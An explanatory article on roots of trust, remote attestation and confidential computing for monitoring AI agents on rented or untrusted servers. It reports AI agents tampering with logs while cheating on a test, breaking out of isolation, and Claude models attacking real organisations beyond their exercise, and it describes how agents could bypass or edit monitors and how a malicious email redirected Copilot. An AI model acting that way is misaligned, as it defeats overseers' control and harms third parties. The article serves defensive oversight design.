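# Where the Root of Trust Should Sit When Overseeing AI Agents in Untrusted Environments

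## What is a root of trust, and why does oversight of an AI agent need one?

A root of trust is a part of a computer that people have to rely on because nothing more basic checks it. Anything else the computer reports about itself, such as which programs it started, is only as reliable as that part. Hardware makers have built roots of trust into ordinary computers since the early 2000s, largely so that owners can detect altered software. AI agents are AI systems that act through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a payment service. Roots of trust matter for these agents because an agent often runs on a machine that the people responsible for it don't own.

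Suppose a company rents a server from a hosting provider to run an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, files them with shell commands and pays them through a payment service. On the same server, the company installs a monitor, a program that logs every tool call and blocks forbidden ones, such as payments above a set limit. The monitor sends its log to the company each evening. The company is the overseer because it wants to know and limit what the agent does. "Host" here means the server hardware together with the provider's software and staff.

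### What the log is worth

Suppose tonight's log lists 400 tool calls, none of them forbidden. The log could be accurate, but the company would receive the same file if someone at the provider had deleted a line, if an intruder had replaced the monitor with a program that writes plausible entries, or if the agent had made a payment by a route the monitor does not watch. A digital signature on the log adds little if the signing key is unprotected on the server, because whoever controls the server can copy the key and sign anything. The log is evidence of what the agent did only if the company has an independent reason to believe that its own monitor was running, unaltered, in a place where it could observe all of the agent's actions.

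The problem predates AI agents, and the US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating trusted computer systems (1985) required systems to protect audit records from modification. Agents make the problem worse in two ways. First, a log can be accurate and still mislead. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, points out that a compromised cloud operator can silently change what a tool returns before the agent sees it. The agent then acts on false data, and a monitor that works correctly records an action that looks reasonable. Second, the agent may interfere with the record. Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that agents in a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models tried to tamper with logs while cheating on a test.

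### Trusted computing base, root of trust, enclave

"Trusted" in this field means relied upon, whether or not the reliance is wise. The trusted computing base is every component whose failure could defeat the security property in question. If the property is "the log is complete", the base includes the monitor, the operating system that passes tool calls to it, the hypervisor (which divides one physical server into several virtual machines), the firmware that starts the server, and the processor. Any of the others can spoil the log even when the monitor's own code is faultless. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term as all the mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a security policy. The Department of Defense added the design rule that the base should be as simple as its job allows, with its boundary drawn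 so that protection survives the failure of anything outside it.

A root of trust is the component at the bottom of that base. The *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that standardised the idea, says that people must trust these components "because misbehavior might not be detected". The ISO/IEC 11889 standard, as quoted in the *root of trust* entry in AKIT, an Estonian security glossary, uses the stronger wording "cannot be detected". Either way, confidence in the root has to come from outside the machine, and the Trusted Computing Group expected it to come partly from technical evaluation by experts. According to NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016), designers often use hardware so that malicious software cannot tamper with the functions the root provides.

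The company can check the components that load after the root. Each stage of start-up can record a fingerprint of the next, and the machine can send the company a signed copy of those records, which is called remote attestation. A component with a recognised fingerprint is still part of the trusted computing base, because an operating system that exactly matches its published version can still have bugs that lose log entries. This kind of root of trust also doesn't prevent anything. The Trusted Computing Group's philosophy is roughly that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must not be able to misreport which states it has been in. The provider could still start an altered monitor on the rented server, but the company would find out and could refuse to hand over the payment credentials.

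An enclave is a region of a processor and its memory that hardware isolates from the rest of the host, including the operating system and the hypervisor. "Trusted execution environment" (TEE) is the broader term. In the common arrangement, which Gloria Z (2026) describes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the processor uses a key that no software can read to encrypt data before sending it to the memory chips. The hypervisor still manages that memory but can read only ciphertext from it. It can also observe which addresses the program accesses and when.

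Intel's SGX isolates a single application in this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, called a confidential virtual machine. Forough and colleagues note that the larger unit suits existing agent software better but has a larger trusted computing base. Moving the company's monitor into either kind of isolated environment is meant to stop the provider's hypervisor from quietly rewriting it, but the processor or its manufacturer still could. The provider can also still switch the server off, but the company would notice.

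### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the US Air Force, gives the standard account of what a monitor has to be. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but its defences were designed to keep outsiders out. Anderson's panel worried about the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who can write and run programs. An agent with a shell is in much the same position.

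The panel proposed a mechanism called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of permitted uses. The list can be laid out as a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each thing it might use. In the company's table, the agent's row would have "read" in the invoice folder column, "pay up to the limit" in the payment service column, and nothing in the log column. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that enforces such a table.

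**It must always be invoked.** Anderson (1972) reasoned in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same demands, and that this includes the operating system. On the rented server, a monitor that sees only the agent's declared tool calls fails this requirement. The agent can ask to run a script, which the monitor allows, and the script can then contact the payment service directly. One remedy is to give the payment credentials only to the monitor, so that no payment can happen without it.

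**It must be tamper-proof.** A mechanism that someone can alter gives no assurance, however good its rules. If the agent's account on the server can edit the monitor's settings file, the agent can raise its own payment limit. The company can prevent this with ordinary file permissions, but they won't stop the provider from editing the file, because the provider controls the layer underneath them.

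**It must be small enough to check** by analysis and tests that can be shown to be complete. Anderson's example of a system that fails this requirement was Honeywell's GCOS III operating system, whose 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to examine fully. Trying to break in is no substitute, because the panel observed that hired penetration teams can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the state of the system is unknown. The company's monitor might be a few hundred lines long and easy to read, but everything it observes comes through the operating system under it, which is neither short nor easy to read.

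Anderson listed the assumptions behind the concept: the system identifies its users reliably, communications are protected, the hardware works, and the site is physically secure. An Air Force base could supply a guarded computer room, but a company that rents a server depends on a building guarded by people who do not work for it. Roots of trust and enclaves are largely an attempt to recover some of what those assumptions used to provide.

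### Four adversaries

Whether the company's arrangement is good enough depends on whom it has to withstand.

The server's operator is the provider, or any employee or government able to direct it. The operator controls the hypervisor and the start-up process, so without an enclave it can read and change anything on the machine.

An outside intruder starts with no privileges, but after breaking in may hold the same powers as the operator, in which case the same defences apply. Unlike ordinary servers, agents can also be redirected by text they read. Forough and colleagues cite the 2025 EchoLeak exploit, which showed that one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. A malicious invoice might do the same to the company's agent without anyone breaking into the server.

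Someone with physical access can open the case and attach equipment to the wires between processor and memory. This might be a data-centre technician who has no passwords, or the operator, who has them as well as physical access. Published attacks show that enclaves are not tamper-proof against physical access. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a contrary claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets.

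Much writing about enclaves does not treat the agent itself as an adversary. Forough and colleagues consider attacks from outsiders, other customers on the same machine, malicious operators and compromised peer agents, but treat alignment methods as out of scope. Their enclave protects the agent from the host. An overseer also needs to protect the monitor from the agent, and putting both in one enclave creates no barrier between them, so the company has to build that barrier separately. It can do so without first deciding whether the agent "wants" anything, just as Anderson preferred the term "malicious user" partly because it avoided futile arguments about motives.

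### The 2026 incidents at Anthropic

An agent can do damage while doing what its operators asked, as some real cases show. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the review had missed. It came to light in August while the company was gathering transcripts for an outside investigation. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in security exercises built by one outside partner, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration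 had given it access.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, since the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had revised this view, having found that the models explained away signs that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. It also conceded that the models' statements did not justify such strong claims about their beliefs. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. METR,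 an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate. These cases differ from the OpenAI incident of July, in which models exploited an unknown flaw to break out of isolation. They also differ from an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which the model had internet access by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The narrow lesson for the rented server is that beliefs about an environment need checking. Anthropic and its partner both believed that the test machines were sealed off and said so in the instructions, but they had not checked the network paths well enough to discover otherwise. A company that tells its agent it is using a practice version of the payment service should confirm this independently of the agent. The monitor's assumptions about the environment need checking too. When Anthropic tried its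 newer monitors on the old transcripts, the live blocking ones caught the behaviour reliably, but the ones that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they adopted the model's stated view that nothing around it was real. A root of trust probably would not have prevented any of this, since a machine can start exactly the right software and still have an open connection to the internet.

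### Four settings

The same agent, monitor and log can sit in very different hands.

A large cloud provider is a known firm with contracts and a reputation to lose, and it controls who enters its buildings. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a personal agent in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and uses attestation to verify that the exact software image they chose is running. The enclave doesn't protect data after the software sends it out, so when the agent sends prompts to an outside language model, the model's provider reads them.

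When a customer owns the hardware, the overseer is typically a firm that supplies an agent to run on the customer's premises. The customer has administrator rights and physical access to the servers, and may have reasons to loosen the monitor's limits.

An open network that anyone may join is an even harder case. The operators can be anonymous, they have physical control of their machines, and they may earn money by faking the work. No contract backs the attestation, so trust has to depend almost entirely on the technical evidence.

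In a rival state's data centre, the overseer might be a foreign government or an inspectorate checking compliance with an agreement to limit AI development. Gloria Z thinks such an agreement would not work without verification, because the incentives to cheat in secret are extreme. She considers the biggest obstacle to be the difficulty of auditing the hardware. The adversary has a state's budget and unlimited time alone with the machine.

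### Integrity before confidentiality

Enclave makers mostly advertise confidentiality, the assurance that nobody else can read the data. Oversight depends first on integrity, the assurance that nobody has changed the monitor, its rules or its records without detection. If the hosting provider can read the company's log but not alter it, the company loses some privacy but still knows what its agent did. If the provider can alter the log, the company may learn nothing useful from it, even if the provider cannot read it.

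Forough and colleagues set out nine security goals. A trustworthy log depends mainly on the ones about integrity and origin: that the intended code is running, that nobody has altered tool calls, that messages and results come from their stated sources, and that evidence is recent rather than replayed. The goals of keeping prompts, model weights and memory secret serve other purposes, which some overseers will also need. For example, a firm supplying its model to a customer's server room wants to protect the weights, and a state is unlikely to admit a monitor that exposes everything else in the building.

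Privacy depends on integrity more than the reverse. As Gloria Z puts it, "you can't have privacy without integrity", since altered code could send the data elsewhere. But integrity also needs a few secrets, above all the attestation key, the private key that signs a machine's reports about itself. An attacker who reads the company's invoices out of an enclave causes a leak, but one who reads out the attestation key can sign a report that the monitor is running when it is not, and the company will believe the next log.

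## How does a machine prove which software it started?

The company that rents the server wants evidence that the machine started the company's own monitor, on an operating system the company recognises. It relies on measured boot, a procedure in which each stage of start-up records a fingerprint of the next in a place where later software can't erase it. A report from the operating system itself wouldn't be enough, because an altered one could produce the expected report.

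These fingerprints are called measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a number, typically 256 or 384 bits long, that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

### Measured boot and secure boot

When a server resets, its processor first runs a small piece of code installed by the manufacturer. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), the industry standard for measured boot on PCs, allows this code to be changed only by means the manufacturer controls. From then on, each program must measure the next one before handing control to it.

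The immutable code therefore hashes the rest of the firmware, records the hash and then starts that firmware. The firmware sets up the hardware, then does the same for the bootloader, a small program that finds and loads the operating system. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can also hash applications and record the hashes as it loads them. The company's monitor is an application, so its hash comes near the end of the record.

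If an intruder replaces the bootloader, the firmware records the altered bootloader's hash before running it. The altered bootloader can then record a false measurement for the kernel, but a checker who sees an unfamiliar bootloader hash has no reason to believe any later entry.

In secure boot, by contrast, each stage checks the next program's digital signature and blocks the program if the signature is missing or comes from a signer who isn't on an approved list. On the rented server, the provider manages that list, so it could add its own key, sign an altered kernel and start it with secure boot switched on. The company, which is elsewhere, would see nothing unusual. Measured boot doesn't block any program, so it would also let the altered kernel run, but it would record the kernel's hash.

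Many machines use both. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation for a widely used open-source firmware, describes how the firmware records the secure boot settings, the lists of approved and forbidden signatures, and the entry it used to approve each program. A remote checker can then find out whether secure boot was on and whose signature allowed the bootloader to run.

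### The register and the event log

The measurements go into a register that software can't write to directly. Software can only extend it:

new value = Hash(old value || measurement)

The two bars mean that the machine joins the two numbers end to end before hashing them. The register returns to a fixed starting value only when the whole machine resets. The Trusted Computing Group's standard requires this because a program that could reset the register alone could replace the record with a clean one.

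A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. The register starts at 00, and the "hash" is the remainder after dividing the joined four-digit number by 97. The firmware measures as 21, the bootloader as 46 and the kernel as 83. Joining 00 and 21 gives 0021, which leaves 21. Joining 21 and 46 gives 2146, which leaves 12, and joining 12 and 83 gives 1283, which leaves 22.

| Start-up | Measurements in order | Register after each stage |
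|---|---|---|
| As expected | 21, 46, 83 | 21, 12, **22** |
| Altered bootloader | 21, 47, 83 | 21, 13, **25** |
| Bootloader and kernel swapped | 21, 83, 46 | 21, 49, **96** |

The toy hash is easy to cheat. The intruder with the altered bootloader could get back to 22 by recording 80 for the kernel, because 1380 also leaves 22. With a real 256-bit hash, finding such a number would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

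Any difference in the record changes the final value, so firmware writers have to leave out data that varies for harmless reasons. TianoCore's rules exclude the system clock, fan speeds and battery level. They also exclude serial numbers, so that the record identifies a type of machine rather than an individual one.

A final value of 25 shows that something was wrong, but not what. So the firmware also keeps an event log, which lists every measurement and describes what was measured. *PCR Boot Events*, from the open-source networking project strongSwan, reproduces one Ubuntu machine's log, with 136 entries that went into the registers. The log sits in ordinary memory, where anyone who controls the machine can edit it. The checker therefore replays it, starting from the fixed value and applying the formula to each entry in turn. If the result differs from the register, the log is false or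 incomplete.

To decide whether the listed programs are acceptable, the checker also needs reference values, which are the hashes of known good versions. The company can compute these for its own monitor, but for the server's firmware it depends on the manufacturer, which can publish them in a signed manifest. This part is less settled than the hashing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, has been working on a common format for reference values, but its *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed the format as a draft in early 2026.

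### The Trusted Platform Module

On most PCs and servers, the registers are in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), often a small separate chip soldered to the main board. A typical TPM has 24 registers. By convention, the firmware uses registers 0 to 7 and the operating system uses 8 to 15. Most even-numbered firmware registers hold measurements of code and the odd-numbered ones hold measurements of configuration, so a checker can treat a changed setting differently from a changed program.

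The TPM also holds private keys that never leave it. When someone sends it a random number, it can sign that number together with the current register values. This signed statement, called a quote, lets a remote party trust the register values without trusting the operating system that delivers them. The TPM can also seal a secret, which means encrypting it so that the chip will decrypt it only while chosen registers hold chosen values. The chip checks the registers locally and either decrypts the secret or does not, with no event log to explain a failure.

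A TPM relies on another component to send it measurements, so a checker has to rely on both, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (IETF RFC 9334). Under the Trusted Computing Group's standard, if the firmware can't take a required measurement, it must put an error value into all eight of its registers. This prevents later software from building a normal-looking record on top of the gap. If the immutable code can't start the TPM at all, the standard requires it to cut off access to the chip, or to shut down or restart the machine. Otherwise, later code might start the TPM and record a false history.

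### DICE

The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes DICE, an alternative for components without access to a TPM. DICE uses the measurements to derive the device's keys instead of collecting the measurements in a register.

Each device has its own random secret, which only the DICE code can read after a reset. DICE hashes the first program it is about to start and combines the result with the device secret. One permitted formula is

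new secret = HMAC(device secret, Hash(program))

where HMAC is a standard hash function that takes a key. DICE then locks the device secret until the next reset, erases any copies from memory, and passes the new secret to the program. If malware has replaced the program, it receives a different secret and can't work backwards to the device secret or sideways to the secret that the genuine program would have had.

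The same step can repeat up the chain. In Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a design from an open-source project for embedded software, each layer uses its own secret in place of the device secret to compute the next layer's secret. Each secret also yields a key pair, and each layer uses its private key to sign a certificate containing the next layer's public key and measurements. Before handing over control, the layer must destroy its secret or lock it away. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference apply this scheme to firmware, then a bootloader, then the Linux kernel.

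With DICE, a checker receives a chain of certificates that begins with the manufacturer and ends with the running software. An altered bootloader still gets a certificate, but the certificate contains an unfamiliar hash. The altered software also can't use the old key, whereas a TPM keeps using the same key to sign the changed values.

A security patch also changes the secrets, so the device can no longer read anything it encrypted with the old ones. For stored data, Pigweed's design has a separate secret that depends on who is authorised to sign the software and stays the same from one version to the next. This secret protects the data from another signer's software, but not from an older, buggy version by the same signer. None of these secrets changes when the DICE code itself changes. A manufacturer may be able to update that code, and the measurements would not change, so people also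 have to trust the code and its update process.

### Measuring a confidential virtual machine

To check an ordinary rented server, the company would have to recognise the provider's firmware and hypervisor. The hardware is supposed to protect a confidential virtual machine from both, so its record is shorter and starts with the contents of the virtual machine.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the firm Confidential.ai, describes how AMD's version works. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores. The hypervisor loads the new virtual machine's memory in 4-kilobyte pages. For each page, the Secure Processor computes a new digest by hashing together the previous digest, the hash of the page's contents, the address where the page will go, its type and its access permissions. The TPM's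 registers are built up in the same way. If the hypervisor changes a page, puts it at another address or loads the pages in a different order, the final launch digest changes.

In a typical launch, the digest covers the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel, the kernel's start-up options, the processor's initial state and a small bundle of files that Linux unpacks into memory first. It doesn't cover files that the machine reads from disk later, which is one of several limits on what an attestation shows about an agent. The company can make the digest cover its monitor by putting the monitor in the initial bundle. The company can also include a hash of the disk image in the start-up options and have the kernel check the disk against that hash.

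The company also needs to know the right digest in advance. Tools can calculate it from the components, but each component has to build to exactly the same bytes every time. A timestamp inside one program is enough to make an untampered virtual machine fail the check.

Intel's TDX achieves much the same result with the TDX module, software that runs in a protected mode of the processor and hashes the initial memory into a value named MRTD. TDX also has four registers that software inside the virtual machine can extend while it runs, much like a TPM's. In a common arrangement, MRTD covers only the virtual firmware, and the registers record the later stages of start-up. SEV-SNP has no such registers of its own. Asad and colleagues describe an add-on in which a small program runs a virtual TPM inside the virtual machine, at a higher hardware privilege level than the operating system, so that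 even a compromised kernel can't access the TPM's keys.

Software inside either kind of virtual machine can ask the hardware for a signed report. AMD's is about a kilobyte long. The fields that an overseer is likely to care about correspond fairly well:

| What the overseer wants to know | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| What was in memory at launch | MEASUREMENT | MRTD |
| What started afterwards | A virtual TPM, if there is one | RTMR0 to RTMR3 |
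| Which request the report answers | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes chosen by the software inside | REPORTDATA, the same |
| Whether debugging is allowed | POLICY | TDATTRIBUTES |
| How recent the vendor's protective code is | REPORTED_TCB | TEE_TCB_SVN |
| Who signs | The Secure Processor, with a key specific to the chip | Intel's Quoting Enclave, a small isolated program |

An AMD chip derives its signing key from secrets fused into it at the factory and from its firmware version numbers, so a firmware update changes the key. An Intel processor first produces a report that only the same machine can check. Intel's Quoting Enclave then checks the report and signs a version that remote parties can verify. In both cases, a chain of certificates links the signature to the vendor's root key.

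With only a launch digest, as with measured boot, the hypervisor can start an altered virtual machine and the company finds out later. SEV-SNP has an optional feature closer to secure boot. The company signs a statement of the digest it expects, and the hypervisor passes the statement to the Secure Processor, which cancels the launch if the actual digest differs. A dishonest provider could omit the statement or substitute its own, but the company would notice because the reports include a hash of the key that signed the statement.

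### From random challenge to payment credential

RFC 9334 divides attestation into roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party acts on the judgement. The verifier depends on an endorser, normally the hardware maker, to vouch for the attester's key, and on someone to supply the reference values.

In the company's case, assuming an AMD server, the attester is the virtual machine that contains the monitor, together with the Secure Processor. AMD is the endorser, and the company's developers supply the reference values. The verifier is a program on a computer in the company's office. The relying party is the company's key server, which holds the credential for the payment service. One organisation can fill several roles, but the company shouldn't let the provider run the verifier, because the provider would then be approving its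 own server.

A single attestation goes like this:

1. The key server sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. Software in the virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys for an encrypted connection. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and asks for a report with that hash in the 64-byte field.
3. The Secure Processor fills in the other fields and signs the report. The virtual machine sends the report and the public key to the key server, which passes them to the verifier.
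4. The verifier checks the evidence and returns a result.
5. If the result satisfies the key server's own policy, the key server encrypts the payment credential so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it, and sends it.

The verifier first checks the certificate chain, in which AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the chip's key. A provider could sign a convincing fake report with its own key, but it couldn't produce AMD's certificate for that key. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could supply a fake one to a verifier that downloads it each time. The verifier also checks that AMD hasn't revoked the certificate. It then checks the report's signature to confirm that the report hasn't changed since the Secure Processor signed it.

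An old report would also pass these two checks, so the verifier recomputes the hash of the nonce and the public key and compares it with the 64-byte field. An old report fails this comparison because its hash was computed from a different nonce. Including the public key prevents the provider from forwarding the challenge to an unaltered copy of the company's virtual machine and presenting that copy's genuine report over a connection that ends in an altered machine.

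The verifier next compares the launch digest with the reference value. If they match, the virtual machine started with the company's unaltered kernel and monitor. The verifier also checks that debugging is off, since the hypervisor can inspect a debuggable virtual machine, and that AMD's firmware is not an old version with known flaws. Finally, it checks that the report shows the privilege level the company expects, which matters if a small protected program and a larger operating system share the virtual machine and either can request reports.

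An intruder who had a copy of the company's image could also pass all the checks so far on their own genuine AMD server. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can limit its trust to particular devices, which is often important because physical possession of a device makes other attacks possible. AMD's reports normally include an identifier for the chip, so the company could check it against a list of the provider's machines. Some cloud providers would rather not reveal which chip a customer is on, so AMD offers them a different signing key whose certificates leave the identifier out. The company can't make this check from those certificates.

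RFC 9334 allows three ways to establish that evidence is recent: nonces, signed timestamps, and identifiers that a third party sends out at intervals to everyone involved. Many enclaves have no clock of their own, and the host controls the clock outside. A nonce doesn't require a clock, but it only shows that the signature is recent. The launch digest in a report signed a second ago may describe a start-up that happened weeks earlier.

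Birkholz and colleagues call the route from the key server to the verifier and back the background-check model. In their passport model, the attester first takes its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to each service it uses. This would suit an agent that uses dozens of services, because none of them would need to be able to read AMD's reports. But the agent may keep presenting a result after its machine has changed.

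Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried several of these checks on a record of an AI agent's action. The TPM quote included a nonce and a hash of the recorded outcome, and one register held a measurement representing the model. A fresh quote from the expected state passed. After Sokolov changed the model's measurement, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference values. The first quote failed when replayed against a new nonce, and a forged outcome failed because its hash was not the one in the quote. The experiment used a software TPM emulator and a stand-in value for the model's measurement, so it confirms that the checks distinguish these failures but gives no evidence about real hardware. The company could do the same with its evening log by sending a nonce and having the monitor request a report containing a hash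 of the nonce and the log. This would tie the log to a virtual machine that started with the company's software.

### Releasing the secret

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a verifier which only logs attestations "in a place nobody checks" has no effect on security. Attestation-gated key release makes access to a credential depend on the result. The payment credential isn't in the virtual machine's image or on the provider's disks, and the key server sends it only after the evidence passes.

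The arrangement also protects the credential if the provider blocks the report or cuts the connection to the verifier, because the key server keeps the credential until it has a positive result. The company loses a day's work, but no payment goes out unobserved. Under RFC 9334, a relying party likewise treats an attester as non-compliant until it receives an authentic result that satisfies its policy. In one of the document's examples, a manufacturer ships a machine-learning model in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation.

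A key server can't take back a secret it has already sent. If the company releases a permanent payment credential in the morning and the virtual machine fails a later check, the machine still has the credential in its memory. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) suggest issuing and renewing a program's credentials based on its current attestation result. The company could issue payment tokens that last ten minutes and require a new report before each renewal.

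### Adding the GPU

So far the evidence covers the processor and its memory. If the company's agent sends prompts to an outside model provider, the model runs on someone else's machine and would need an attestation from there. If the company instead runs an open-weight model on the rented server, the model does most of its computing on a GPU, a separate device with its own firmware and memory. AMD's report on the virtual machine contains no measurement of the GPU.

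NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the H100. Each of these GPUs holds a private key, with certificates leading back to NVIDIA, and can sign a report that describes its firmware and settings and includes a nonce. A verifier checks the report using the same steps as before, with NVIDIA as the endorser and its published measurements as the reference values.

Two valid reports don't show that the two devices are working together. The provider could send the report from the company's virtual machine along with one from a GPU with unaltered firmware in another rack, while the virtual machine uses a GPU with altered firmware. Something has to link the two reports, usually the software inside the virtual machine, because the launch digest already covers that software.

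That software queries the GPU directly over SPDM, a standard protocol that lets a device prove its identity, report its measurements and agree on encryption keys. The encrypted connection runs from the GPU to the inside of the virtual machine, so the host's operating system carries the traffic but cannot read it. The software then hashes the GPU's report and puts the hash into the 64-byte field of its own report, together with the nonce and its public key. AMD's signature shows the company which software started in the virtual machine. The company wrote that software to include a report only from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted connection, so NVIDIA's signature on the GPU's report shows what firmware that GPU is running.

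RFC 9334 calls this pattern a composite device with a lead attester. Its example is a large network router in which each slot produces its own evidence and the main slot collects it all for the verifier. The RFC also allows the lead attester to evaluate the other parts itself and pass on only its conclusions. The company would then have less data to handle, but the rules for acceptable GPU firmware would be inside the virtual machine. If the company built them into the measured image, it would have to produce a new image, with a new launch digest, whenever NVIDIA issued an update. If the office verifier receives the GPU's full report instead, the company can change the rules there.

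An ordinary server can combine the records in its firmware. TianoCore's documentation describes firmware that requests measurements from each SPDM-capable device during start-up and adds them to the TPM's registers. This doesn't help a confidential virtual machine much, because the firmware belongs to the provider and is outside the trust boundary. On newer AMD processors, Trusted I/O brings an attested device inside the boundary and lets it read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. Without it, the virtual machine and the GPU have to exchange encrypted data through memory that the hypervisor can read. The AMD report shows whether Trusted I/O is on.

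The GPU's report covers its firmware but not the model, whose weights are data that the virtual machine sends to the GPU. If the company wants to know which model is running, its own measured software has to check the weights before loading them.

Large models run on many accelerators, and each adds an attestation report that can fail. The Trusted Computing Group warns that AI supercomputers have almost no slack, so widespread failures could leave a whole machine idle. It also warns that one wrong signal could cause hardware worth millions to be condemned. It wants attestation to become reliable enough that nearly every failure reflects a real problem. Until then, an operator with an idle cluster has a strong incentive to ask the overseer to ignore a failed check.

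## Which components must an oversight scheme trust?

The company learns from a passing attestation which programs started on the rented server. It still has to rely on those programs to behave well, on the hardware that reported them, and on its own office computers, which checked the report. All of these are part of the oversight scheme's trusted computing base.

### The inventory

The table applies to a setup where the monitor and agent run in one AMD confidential virtual machine, an open-weight model runs on an NVIDIA GPU in the same server, and the key server and verifier are in the company's office. It is ordered from the hardware up.

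| Component | Who supplies it | What its failure lets happen |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and its microcode (updatable instructions inside the chip) | AMD | The provider reads or changes the virtual machine's memory |
| Secure Processor and its firmware | AMD | An attacker obtains a valid report for software that never started |
| The virtual machine's firmware | An open-source project, or the provider | An altered kernel starts behind a normal-looking record |
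| Guest kernel | Linux developers; the company picks the version | The agent breaks out of its own account and edits the monitor or the log |
| GPU, its firmware and its driver | NVIDIA | Someone reads the prompts or changes the model's answers |
| Monitor code | The company | A tool call goes unrecorded, or a forbidden one goes through |
| Model that the monitor consults, if any | An AI developer, sometimes the one behind the agent's own model | The monitor approves a harmful action |
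| Policy file | The company | The monitor correctly applies a wrong rule |
| Log, with the counter that numbers its entries | The company's software, on the provider's disks | An old or shortened log passes for the whole one |
| Key-release service | The company | An altered machine receives the payment credential |
| Verifier and reference values | The company, with values from AMD and NVIDIA | Altered or outdated software passes the check |

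The table omits the provider's hypervisor, host operating system and staff because a confidential virtual machine is meant to remove them from the trusted computing base. The computer on which the company compiles its monitor arguably belongs in the table. Forough and colleagues point out that code with a backdoor added before measurement will still attest correctly and run with the backdoor in place.

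A hardware fault, near the top of the table, usually compromises everything that runs on that hardware. The company is more likely to cause a fault near the bottom, because it writes and edits those parts itself. For example, a policy might limit an agent to one purchase by counting calls to a tool named "buy_item". If whoever writes the counting rule misspells that name, the count stays at zero and the agent can keep buying.

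Forough and colleagues reduce the list to four assumptions. The hardware and its attestation work as specified, the measured code is the code the relying party meant to trust, standard cryptography holds, and the verifier checks results, freshness and policy correctly before it releases anything. The verifier may be a program that the company wrote quickly in-house. If a bug makes it skip the nonce check, the provider can replay an old report even if AMD's hardware works as specified.

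### Recording, blocking and privacy

To get an accurate record of tool calls, the company must trust the processor, the Secure Processor, the virtual machine's firmware and kernel, the monitor's code, the log and the verifier. It doesn't need to trust the GPU. If a faulty GPU changes the model's answers, the agent may try to pay the wrong supplier, but the log will still record the attempt accurately. An incorrect policy file doesn't make the record inaccurate either.

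Encryption and a signature don't stop a host from replacing the log with an older copy, because the older copy's signature is still valid. Forough and colleagues note that many enclaves can prove which code they run but give weaker guarantees about stored state, so a host may be able to restore an enclave to an older snapshot. Numbering the log entries helps only if the latest number is stored where the host can't roll it back, such as in the company's office.

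To block a forbidden payment, the company must also trust the policy file, the key-release service and any model the monitor consults, and the monitor must decide before the payment goes out. The company doesn't need to trust the log unless a rule depends on past activity. A daily spending cap is one such rule, because the monitor needs the total it has already approved that day. If that total is out of date, the agent could spend the same allowance twice.

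To keep the invoices private, the scheme must also trust the GPU and its driver, since the invoices pass through them as prompts, and every outside service that receives the data. Privacy can fail even when every component works as designed. Forough and colleagues say a host may still observe metadata, including which tool the agent called, when it delegated work and how many rounds a task took. From traffic alone, the provider might work out roughly how many invoices the company pays and on which days.

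A leak in the GPU would therefore expose the invoices, but the log would still be accurate and the payment limit would still be enforced. An extra zero in the policy file would allow an oversized payment, but the monitor would still record it correctly and keep it private.

### The host can always stop the service

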